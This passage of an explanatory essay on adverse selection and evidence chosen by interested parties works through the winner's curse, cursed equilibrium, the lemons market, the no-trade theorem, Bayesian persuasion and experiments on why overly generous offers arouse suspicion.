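Auctions can produce a similar loss even when the seller has no secret. If many firms estimate the value of the same oil field, the firm that overestimates it most is likely to bid highest, so winning is evidence that its estimate was too high. This is the *winner's curse*. Thaler describes 48 classroom auctions of jars each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

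The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that only 22% were profitable. Another, using different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that firms made money overall, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Professional experience may help only in familiar settings. Construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a laboratory auction.

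### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005) model this error in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In their model, each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The number χ (chi) measures the size of the mistake. A player with χ = 0 is fully rational. A player with χ = 1, whom they call fully cursed, is a naive reasoner who sees no connection between the other players' actions and their information. Players with values in between see part of the connection.

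A fully cursed bidder for the company knows that the owner will accept a bid of *B* with probability *B*/100. But she believes that any company she gets will be worth $75 to her on average, so she expects to earn

(*B*/100) × (75 − *B*)

This is largest at *B* = 37.5. With χ = 1/2, the model predicts a bid of $30.

Most subjects facing an owner bid even more than $37.50, so the model explains only part of their overbidding. It does better at explaining why the same mistake can lead people to bid too little. Suppose the company is worth three times as much to the bidder as to the owner. She should then bid $100, because each increase brings in better companies as well as more of them. A fully cursed bidder overlooks the improvement in quality and bids $75. Eyster and Rabin re-examined an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman that tested for errors in both directions:

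| Version | Rational bid | Fully cursed bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error should have no effect | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Error should raise bids | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Error should lower bids | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A general taste for high bids would not explain the last row.

The card experiment is harder to reconcile with the model, since cards have no knowledge for the bidder to misjudge. Charness and Levin add that even if we treat the computer as a seller, the model predicts bids of zero in the version with two values, where many people bid 99. But they accept that their findings may be compatible with the broader idea behind the model, that people do not look for the connection between whether a bid succeeds and what it buys. The model also implausibly implies that a cursed bidder will make a positive offer even for a company she knows is worth less to her than to its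 owner. Later work, including *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023), extends the model to games with several stages.

### The market for lemons

The company problem is a version of one the economist George Akerlof published in 1970. He used the market for used cars, where bad cars are called "lemons" in American slang, to ask what adverse selection does to a whole market.

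Suppose cars are worth anything from £0 to £10,000 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Each owner knows what his car is worth, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price.

1. The average car is worth £5,000 to its owner and £7,500 to a buyer, so buyers start by offering £7,500.
2. Owners whose cars are worth more than £7,500 keep them. The cars still for sale are worth £3,750 on average to their owners and £5,625 to buyers.
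3. Buyers who realise this offer no more than £5,625. Owners of cars worth between £5,625 and £7,500 then withdraw too, and the remaining cars are worth about £4,219 to buyers.

Each round cuts the price by a quarter and drives out the best remaining cars. After ten more rounds, a price of £7,500 would fall to about £420, and no positive price is stable. The owner of a good car cannot sell it for what it is worth, even though he is honest and many buyers would pay that much if they could tell the car was good.

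The market does not always collapse completely. If the worst car were worth £2,000 to its owner instead of nothing, the same process would stop at £6,000. Owners who valued their cars at between £2,000 and £6,000 would sell, and buyers would value those cars at £6,000 on average. The better half of the cars would stay off the market. Inspections and guarantees can bring some of them back by letting buyers distinguish good cars from bad.

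Eyster and Rabin use a simpler version to show how cursed buyers can sustain a market in which only lemons are sold. A car costs $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller will sell at that price only if the car is a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer expects it to be worth $1,500 and buys it. In their model, anyone with χ above 2/3 makes the same mistake.

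### The no-trade theorem

In the lemons market only one side has private information. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked what happens when each side knows something that the other does not. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- Before the private information arrives, no trade could make one person better off without making another worse off. Nobody needs cash, insurance or someone else's goods.
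- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- People agree on how to interpret new evidence, although they may start with different beliefs about what is likely.
- When they trade, it is *common knowledge* that everyone finds the trade acceptable. Each person knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Under these conditions private information gives nobody a reason to trade. If people actively dislike risk, they do not trade at all.

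The proof works by contradiction. Suppose two people both want to trade after receiving their information, at least one of them strictly gains, and their willingness is common knowledge. They could have agreed beforehand to make this trade whenever such a situation arose. That agreement would have made one of them better off on average and neither worse off. But under the first assumption, no such improvement was available.

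Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the role of common knowledge with a one-dollar bet. The first player wins if outcome A occurs, and the second wins if outcome B occurs. One of five signals has occurred, and each player has only partial information about which.

| Signal | Probability of signal and A | Probability of signal and B | First player knows it is | Second player knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
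| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 has occurred. The first player knows that the signal is 3 or 4, which makes A twice as likely as B. The second knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes B twice as likely as A. If both are naive, they both accept, and each expects to win two times in three.

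The first player still bets even if she thinks one step ahead. She considers whether the second player would accept under signal 3 and under signal 4. On his own information he would accept under either, so she concludes that she learns nothing from his acceptance.

A more careful player starts with the signals at the ends of the table. Under signal 1, the second player knows that A is four times as likely as B, so he refuses. If the first player has narrowed the signal to 1 or 2, she should realise that he will accept only under signal 2, when B is three times as likely as A, so she should refuse too. By the same reasoning, the second player should refuse when he has narrowed the signal to 4 or 5. Both would then accept only under signal 3, when A and B are equally likely. Neither can expect to gain, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly declines.

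Milgrom and Stokey mention that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Most real traders probably don't reason as carefully as the argument requires. Eyster and Rabin show that cursed traders may make trades that rational ones would refuse. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form. These limits make the theorem more useful as a benchmark than as a description of markets. When two people do trade, at least one of its assumptions must fail, and it would help a buyer to know which.

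### Offers with a reason to exist

People trade all the time, and usually both sides gain. A farmer has more grain than he can eat, a retired couple no longer need four bedrooms, and a homeowner pays an insurer more than her expected loss because a fire would ruin her. The theorem is consistent with this because its first assumption rules out such motives. Where such motives exist, the other party's willingness to deal has an explanation besides superior knowledge, so it is weaker evidence that the deal is bad.

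The company problem can show how much an owner's personal reason for selling affects the bidder's profit. Suppose that some owners must sell for personal reasons and will accept $60 whatever the company is worth, while the rest accept only if *V* is 60 or less. A company bought from an owner who must sell is worth $75 to the bidder on average, a gain of $15. The other owners accept 60% of the time, and the bidder loses an average of $15 on each of those purchases, or $9 per offer. The bidder breaks even if three in eight owners must sell, because 3 × 15 = 5 × 9. If more than that must sell, the $60 bid makes a profit on average, though it would lose money if every owner had a choice.

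A difference in tastes works the same way. Someone who wants a particular house because it is next to her mother's may value it at far more than twice what it is worth to its owner. She can still expect to gain from buying it despite some adverse selection, as the bidder in the company problem could when the multiple was 3.

A seller's reason for offering a low price is reassuring only if it is real and the buyer can see evidence of it. "I'm moving abroad on Saturday" is easy to say, and someone selling a car with a failing gearbox has a motive to say it. A removal van outside the house is better evidence. The reason also has to account for the size of the discount, since a seller in a hurry might take 10% off the price but would seldom need to take off 80%.

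### Bets and better-informed opponents

Unless one party to a bet is hedging a risk or betting for fun, each side accepts because it expects to win, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. If she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2, her price is 50p. De Finetti recognised that this well-known definition has a problem if the person on the other side may be better informed, because the bet then becomes a strategic game.

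Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and a ticket pays £1 if it rains. There is a 20% chance that her opponent already knows whether it will rain, and otherwise he buys or sells at random. If he offers to sell her a ticket, her probability of rain should fall to 40%, because an informed opponent would sell only if he knew it would stay dry. If he offers to buy one from her, it should rise to 60%. She should therefore pay no more than 40p for a ticket and charge at least 60p. She can refuse to trade at 50p without being inconsistent, because his choice to buy or sell gives her new evidence.

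The statistician Joseph Kadane applied a similar idea to two puzzles about rational choice. In one version of the puzzle Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 if she draws the winning colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins. No fixed estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences, because if red is less than 50% likely there, black must be more than 50% likely.

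The pattern appears to violate *expected utility theory*, which holds that a rational person chooses the option with the highest average value, weighted by her own probabilities. Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, replied that those probabilities may include a chance that the person making the offers is behaving strategically. If the player thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has removed every ball of her winning colour, and otherwise considers the colours equally likely, her chance of winning from the unknown urn is 45%. The chance is the same for either winning colour, because she suspects that the person would rig the urn against whichever one she needs. Preferring the known urn both times is then consistent with the theory.

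Kadane argues that suspicion also resolves economist Maurice Allais's puzzle. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and expected utility theory does not allow both choices if the stated odds are accurate. A player who suspects that gambles may not pay out has more reason to take the certain million. In the second choice both options are gambles, so suspicion affects them equally.

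One difficulty for Kadane's account is that a player can protect herself against a rigged urn by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on, as the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961. As with the slot machines, a fair coin guarantees her a 1/2 chance of winning if the contents of the urn are already settled, so fear of rigging gives her no reason to avoid the unknown urn. Yet many subjects in experiments prefer the known urn even when they can choose the winning colour themselves. Suspicion could explain this only if they think someone can change the balls after they choose, or if they carry over a habit of caution from bets where rigging is possible.

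Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, explains the preference for the known urn without assuming that the unknown one is rigged. He argues that chances of winning may have diminishing value, as extra money does, so the first 50 percentage points would be worth more to a player than the next 50. The known urn gives her a 50% chance for certain, while the unknown one may give her anything from 0% to 100%. If she values a chance *c* at √*c*, a certain 50% is worth about 0.71 to her. If every proportion of red balls is equally likely, the unknown urn is worth only about 0.67, even though its chances also average 50%. If Bradley is right, she should still prefer the known urn when a machine she trusts fills the unknown one at random, whereas a preference based on suspicion should disappear.

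The company experiments also seem to conflict with the idea that people are generally sceptical of offers. Most subjects bid far too much when the owner had inside knowledge, even though the instructions described his advantage. People may find it easier to imagine someone tampering with an urn than to work out what an honest owner's acceptance would imply about his company.

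## When someone else chooses your evidence

The owner in the company problem could only accept or refuse a bid. Many sellers can also choose what the buyer sees before she decides. A naive buyer may start with a prior that is too favourable to such a seller's claim, or she may misjudge how likely the evidence would have been if the claim were false. An old confidence trick shows the first mistake almost in isolation.

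### The mail-order prophet

A stranger writes to tell a woman that he can predict the stock market and that a certain share will rise by the end of the month. He is right, and his next five monthly letters are right too. Then he asks for money. She does not know that he first wrote to 64 people, telling half of them that the share would rise and half that it would fall. Each month he dropped everyone who had got a wrong forecast and split the rest the same way. After six months and 126 letters, one person was certain to have received six correct forecasts in a row, whatever the market did.

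Her six letters are still evidence, even though the scam always produces a perfect record for somebody. The chance that all six forecasts come true at any particular address is 1/64 under the scam, the same as if the writer were guessing. A run of *n* correct forecasts therefore favours, by 2^*n* to 1, a prophet who is never wrong over either a scammer or a guesser. She would calculate the same ratio if she had never heard of the scam, so her likelihoods are sound.

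She has to rely on her prior for protection. Someone who could predict share prices could trade on the forecasts himself or sell them to a bank, and would have little reason to write to strangers. Suppose one in a million people who send such letters is genuine. Ten correct forecasts multiply the odds by 1,024, which brings the probability that the sender is genuine to about 0.1%. Twenty bring it to 51%, but a scammer must start with 1,048,576 addresses to get one recipient that far. If her prior had been one in a hundred, ten correct forecasts would have brought the probability to 91%, and the scammer would have needed only 1,024 addresses.

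The calculation is different for someone who reads about her in a newspaper. A reporter looking for a good story would have found the lucky recipient wherever she lived, so the story would be almost as likely to appear if the predictions were a scam as if they came from a real prophet. The same applies if the scammer introduces her to his next target as a satisfied customer.

### The trick nobody has thought of

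Users of the forum LessWrong debated the case in *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* The original poster, who rejects Bayesian accounts of knowledge, suspected that a Bayesian who had not heard of the scam would have to believe the forecasts. Most replies appealed to the prior. One added that scammers would make the scam less effective for one another, because anyone who had seen a hundred such letters turn out fraudulent would not open the next.

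The original poster objected that these answers assume a reasoner who already knows about scams and has sensible priors, while people who meet something new have neither and do not know what they are missing. Another user replied that the recipient can still consider a trick she has not worked out more likely than a genuine oracle.

To see how much this helps, suppose she gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to "some trick I have not thought of" and assumes that such a trick would make every forecast come true. She still starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the man is a real prophet.

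| Correct forecasts | Chance of a real prophet, if the only rivals are luck and the mailing scam | The same chance, if she also allows for an unknown trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the last column the probability never rises above about 0.1%, because she thought an unknown trick was a thousand times as likely as a prophet, and the forecasts can't help her tell the two apart. This protects her from tricks she hasn't thought of. A mailing scam would need over a billion addresses to reach thirty correct forecasts, but a man could do it with one address by posting each letter after the month has ended, with a forged postmark.

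The drawback of this protection is that a real prophet could never convince her by forecasts alone. It is also unclear what such a vague hypothesis predicts. The opener gave the example of an astronomer in 1901, when Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement of the planets except Mercury's orbit. The astronomer could reserve some probability for theories that nobody had proposed yet, but together those theories could predict almost anything. The opener also asked where new hypotheses come from if Bayes' rule only updates the probabilities of those already listed. Others answered that an ideal reasoner would have listed every hypothesis at the start, and that humans, since they can't do this, may revise the list when they think of a new one.

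Even on that answer, Bayes' rule does not supply the missing hypothesis. This matters more for the astronomer than for the recipient, who needs only a rough idea of how often people get fooled, which ordinary experience can provide. She can also search online, as one participant suggested, for other people who have received such letters. This helps because it may turn up evidence that the letter-writer did not choose, such as a complaint from someone he stopped writing to in the second month.

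### Rigged demonstrations

Most letters in the mailing scam fail. A scammer with only one target needs a method that works every time, so he tailors the evidence to her.

Suppose a man brings his own pack of cards and offers to sell a device that names the colour of a face-down card. The buyer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the device works, a 99 in 1,000 chance that the seller has rigged the pack, and a 900 in 1,000 chance that the seller sincerely believes in a device that only guesses. The seller deals ten cards, and the device names the colour of every one correctly.

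A device that only guesses would make ten correct calls once in 1,024 attempts, so the buyer can nearly rule out an honest mistake. But a prepared pack would produce ten correct calls just as reliably as a working device. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favor of the prepared pack. The chance that the device works has risen from 0.1% to about 1%, and testing another thousand cards from the same pack would leave it at about 1%.

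A naive reasoner treats the pack as if chance had arranged it, so she considers only a working device and a guessing one. She is 53% confident that the device works after ten cards and 99.9% confident after twenty. Her likelihood is wrong, because she puts the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is false at 1/2^*n*, when fraud makes it close to 1. More evidence of the same kind makes her error worse. To learn anything further, the buyer has to change the test so that fraud and a working device would give different results, for instance by using a pack she bought herself.

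### True statements from a clever arguer

A seller can also mislead without preparing anything or saying anything false. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law allows him to make only true statements. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds bear blue stamps more often than empty ones do. The stamp is real evidence. But if the box has enough features to choose from, and the buyer takes every remark at face value, the arguer can make her believe whatever he likes.

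Yudkowsky's solution is to treat the remark as an event that needs explaining. The buyer should ask how likely it is that a speaker who follows this one's rule for choosing what to mention would have said this, if the box held a diamond and if it did not. He illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, both being equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and then announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker selected those tosses. Here are three possible rules:

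| Speaker's rule | What the listener can infer | Likelihood ratio for a heads coin | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks tosses 4, 6 and 9 in advance and says how they landed | Three heads in three tosses | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | At least three heads in ten | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Names every head | Three heads and seven tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

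A naive reasoner gives the first answer every time.

The third rule describes a salesman who will mention every good point he can find. If he lists the heads one at a time in random order, the listener's probability rises from 50% to 59% over the first three, then drops to 6% when he stops, because she now knows there are no more. He would need five heads to leave her at 50%, and six to bring her to 80%.

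People sometimes become more confident of a belief after hearing arguments against it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* argues that this "backfire effect", which psychologists took to be plainly irrational, can be rational. Someone who expects a critic to bring his best argument, and hears a poor one, has some reason to think that no better argument exists.

A paid advocate's case can still be evidence. In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, a clever arguer settles his conclusion before he looks at the boxes, based only on which owner paid him more. A curious inquirer examines the boxes first, so the inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in them. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that a convincing case is usually harder to build for a false claim than for a true one, so finding one is some evidence that the claim is true. Both can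 be right, as in the coin example, where an arguer for heads will argue for heads however the coin lands but cannot choose how many heads there are to list.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome facts. Someone who already knows the strongest arguments for her own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding others, so she should give the facts he mentions their usual weight. Selected evidence is most dangerous to a person who is new to a question and has heard only one side. Courts deal with this by hearing two opposed advocates, on the theory that one of them will have a motive to present each piece of evidence, but most buyers hear only from the seller.

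### What silence is worth

A buyer may not know how many good points a car could have, but she can ask about a particular one and see whether the seller answers. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both conclude that if a seller knows the quality of his product and can prove it at no cost, a buyer should take his silence as bad news.

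Suppose every car has an inspection certificate with a mark from 1 to 5, and each mark is equally common. Sellers may show or hide the certificate, but they cannot forge it.

1. If no seller shows a certificate, buyers assume an average mark of 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can do better by showing theirs.
2. The silent sellers now have marks of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Those with a 3 show theirs.
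3. The average among the rest falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs as well.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and buyers who meet with silence correctly assume the worst.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It differs from adverse selection, in which owners of good cars leave the market because they cannot prove their cars are good. Here they can prove it, so buyers can identify the bad cars.

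The argument depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to show. Suppose that out of 100 sellers, 50 never had their car inspected and the other 50 have certificates, ten with each mark. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass as uninspected. The 70 silent sellers' cars average a mark of about 2.6, so a seller with a 2 gains by keeping quiet, and a buyer who assumed that every silent seller had a 1 would undervalue most of their cars. Sellers may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive or exposes them to lawsuits. Some avoid testing their product so that nobody can ask for the results.

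In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether people draw the inference in a laboratory game without these complications. In each of 45 rounds, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other player then guessed the number to the nearest half. Guessers earned more the closer they were to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess. All 324 participants knew these rules, so silence could only mean that the sender had chosen not to report.

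Senders reported a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time, but reported a 2 in fewer than half of all cases and a 1 in only 11%. The guessers did not mark silence down far enough:

| Group | True average when the sender was silent | Average guess | True average, last 15 rounds | Average guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
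| Feedback after every round, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

In the groups without feedback, the average guess was above 2, so senders earned more by hiding a 2 than by reporting it. Guessing 1 after every silence, as the theory recommends, would also have been a mistake, since about half of the silent senders in those groups had a higher number. The right amount of suspicion depended on how senders behaved, which the guessers misjudged. Those without feedback later estimated that senders had reported 27% or 28% of the 2s, but senders had reported about 42%.

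This error was hard to remove. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten, guessers lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Taking turns as the sender did not help much either, and many people who shrewdly withheld low numbers as senders were too trusting as guessers. After the 45 rounds, one of the groups without feedback saw a summary of how often senders had withheld each number. Its average guess was 2.13 before the summary and 2.17 over the next five rounds, while the true average was 1.61.

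Learning the hidden number after every round did help, and by the end that group's guesses were almost exactly right. In the version of the study published in 2021, Jin and colleagues therefore limit their claim that people are not sceptical enough to settings without repeated feedback. Those settings are common. People buy a house or a car only a few times in their lives, and a diner may never find out how clean the kitchen was. Jin and colleagues point to evidence that the laboratory result also holds for films. Films that studios release without first showing them to critics tend to be worse, and audiences do not seem to allow for this fully.

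### The prosecutor and the judge

The clever arguer and the silent seller both gain from a listener's mistake. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who chooses the evidence can also gain from a listener who makes no mistakes.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to be right as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. He must then report the full result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

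If the prosecutor ordered an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions with a less precise test. He might check whether the defendant's shoe size matches a footprint, for example, instead of checking a fingerprint. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, the test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, works out that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, and convicts. She acquits the other 40. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

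At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants. This assumption is unimportant, because if the test incriminated only 29 innocent defendants, she would strictly prefer to convict, and he would still get 59 convictions.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts only when at least half of the defendants with the same evidence are guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's general form, Bayes' rule restricts the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's beliefs after the evidence average out to her prior. His test satisfies this, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. He benefits because evidence that raises her belief to 50% wins him a conviction, while evidence that lowers it to zero loses him none, since she would have acquitted anyway.

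The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's evidence. Without it, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is again 70.

We can compare her with a judge who takes the result at face value and convicts whenever the investigation points to guilt.

| Investigation | Rational judge: convicted | Rational judge: correct | Face-value judge: convicted | Face-value judge: correct |
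|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Incriminates the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Incriminates everyone | 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 |

The two judges make the same decisions in every row but the last. There, the test incriminates everyone, so it is worthless and the rational judge ignores it. The face-value judge convicts every defendant and is right only 30 times in 100, much worse than if she had heard no evidence. Rational updating thus guarantees that evidence from an interested party will not, on average, make a judge's decisions worse than having none, though it may not make them any better.

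This guarantee depends on her knowing which investigation the prosecutor ran. If he could secretly run five tests and report one, she would have to guess his rule for choosing it, as with the clever arguer. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their assumption is often close to the truth. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider it. Similarly, customers can see which features a software company lets them try in a limited trial version. The assumption also favours the persuader. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he could not gain more under any other arrangement for communicating with a rational listener, so 60% remains the limit even if he is free to lie.

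Someone who sees only a court's decisions can infer little from them. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows that a court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors designed their investigations as well as possible, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. At the opposite extreme, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, or 70% of all defendants.

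A stricter judge gets better evidence. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%, the prosecutor can win at most 30/0.9, or about 33 convictions in 100. To win that many, his test must incriminate only about three innocent defendants, so her verdicts are right 97 times in 100. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he does not underestimate that aversion. If he designed his test for a threshold of 50% and hers was 60%, she would acquit everyone.

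A judge who cares only about being right might therefore want to adopt the 90% standard and announce it before the investigation begins. But she would find it hard to keep, because if the prosecutor brought her evidence that made guilt 75% likely, she would more likely be right in that case if she convicted. A prosecutor who expected her to convict would have no reason to look for stronger evidence.

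## The rule that offers too good to be true are usually false

A buyer seldom knows how a stranger came to make her an offer, but she can see how generous it is. An honest seller who sells a £1,000 camera for £200 gives up £800. A scammer who has no camera gives up nothing, so he can advertise whatever discount brings in the most money. Honest offers therefore become rarer as discounts grow, but false offers don't necessarily become rarer.

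### Counting the offers

Suppose a buyer sees 1,000 offers at 10% off, of which 990 are honest and 10 are scams, so the chance that any one of them is a scam is 1%. At 80% off, she sees one honest offer and 10 scams, so the chance is 10/11, or about 91%. The number of scams is the same at both discounts, and the chance rises only because very few honest sellers offer 80% off. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of a scam increase by a factor of 990, from 1:99 to 10:1.

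The table adds some discounts in between, which are also invented. The camera is worth £1,000 to the buyer. She gains the amount of the discount if the seller is honest and loses what she paid if he is a scammer.

| Discount | Honest offers | Scams | Chance of a scam | Average gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 10 | 1% | £90 |
| 20% | 370 | 10 | 3% | £174 |
| 40% | 50 | 10 | 17% | £233 |
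| 60% | 7 | 10 | 59% | £12 |
| 80% | 1 | 10 | 91% | −£109 |

At first the saving grows faster than the risk, so a bigger discount makes the offer more attractive. At around 40% this reverses, and at 80% the buyer is better off paying more elsewhere. The turning point depends on how quickly honest offers become rarer as discounts grow. It would be higher in a trade where genuine 60% discounts are common, such as end-of-season clothing.

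A scammer who pockets the sale price has some reason to keep it high, since on a £1,000 item he collects £900 from each victim at 10% off and only £200 at 80% off. When he promises a prize or an investment return instead, a larger promise costs him nothing.

### What "too good" has to mean

Taken literally, the saying is empty, because an offer that is too good to be true is false by definition. It is useful only if a buyer can tell that an offer is too good before she knows whether it is false. She can do this if "too good" means more generous than the offerer could have any reason to be.

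The recipient of an offer can ask whether the person making it could have won agreement with a less generous one, and why nobody better placed has already accepted it. A fund manager who advertises risk-free returns of 30% a year raises the same doubt as a mail-order prophet, who could have profited from his forecasts himself if they were reliable.

A clearance sale passes this test. A shop that sells a £100 winter coat for £30 in March needs the space for summer stock, and if a wholesaler would pay only £15 for it, £30 is a good price for the shop too. If the shop sold the same coat for £30 in November, while the shop next door charged £100, the low price would need another explanation.

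An honest offer can look too good to be true because a third party is subsidising it. A taxi company that charges £5 for a ride that costs it £10 looks too generous until the passenger learns that investors are covering the losses in the hope of winning customers who will pay more later. The ride is genuine, although the price may not last.

A stranger who hands out £50 notes in the street has no visible reason to do so, which makes his offer seem too good to be true. The notes may still be real. He may be filming a stunt, giving away an inheritance or distracting people while a partner picks their pockets. A passer-by can conclude only that he has a reason she cannot see, and how much this should worry her depends on what she could lose. She risks little by taking a note from his hand, but a great deal by giving him her bank details so that he can transfer the money.

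### Phantom costs

Many people already reason roughly this way. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. A *phantom cost* is a hidden drawback, real or not, that someone imagines to explain an overly generous offer. Vonasch and colleagues expect people to imagine one when self-interest is the norm in that kind of dealing, the offerer departs from it, and no other reason for the generosity comes to mind.

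In the only experiment with real offers, a student carrying a box of chocolate-chip cookies approached 200 strangers on a university campus. He said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends, and offered each person either a cookie or a cookie plus $2 for eating it. The researchers excluded 18 people, for reasons such as their diet or having guessed that it was a study. Of the rest, 39.4% of those offered only a cookie ate it, compared with 20.5% of those also offered money. Many people said they thought something was wrong with the cookies. RNZ's *Too good to be true?* lists some of their suspicions, including poison, spit and a favour they would owe afterwards. The researchers had planned to approach 100 people and then added another 100, so the exact level of statistical significance deserves some caution, but the difference is large.

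In three online experiments with about 200 people each, participants imagined a stranger's request or offer, with or without a payment of $100. They rated how much they agreed that they would go along with it, from −3 to +3.

| Situation | Average rating without payment | Average rating with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a spare ice cream sandwich | 0.35 | −0.79 |
| Let him into the lobby of their building | −0.41 | −2.16 |
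| Accept a lift home from the airport | −0.58 | −1.69 |

When participants explained their answers about the ice cream, 46% mentioned some risk if it was free, and 71% did if it came with $100. One wrote, "That is too much money for something not to be fishy about the offer."

The wage experiments come closest to the rise and fall in the camera table. In one, 898 people imagined they were construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour, and read a job advertisement offering between $5 and $960. Their willingness to take the job rose until the wage reached about $35, then declined. On a scale from −10 to +10, it averaged 4.09 at $15 and 0.58 at $960. Higher pay excited them more, but it also made them expect harder work, more danger or some other hidden downside. In a similar experiment with 861 people and a truck-driving job that normally paid $20, willingness fell as the wage went from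 $40 to $250. The rise from $20 to $40 was too small to rule out chance.

Vonasch and colleagues repeated the test with 505 people in Iran, using a cleaning job that normally paid 5,000 toman an hour, then about $1.19. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to take the job was 2.01 at half the normal wage, 5.01 at the normal wage and 5.67 at double, but fell to 4.50 at twenty times the normal wage. That top wage was about $24 an hour, which many Americans would consider ordinary, so people were evidently judging how generous the offer was by local standards.

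How suspicious people are of a generous offer also depends on how trusting they are. When a construction job paid $22 instead of $15, distrustful participants expected clearly more hidden drawbacks, while trusting participants expected only slightly more, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What a reason does

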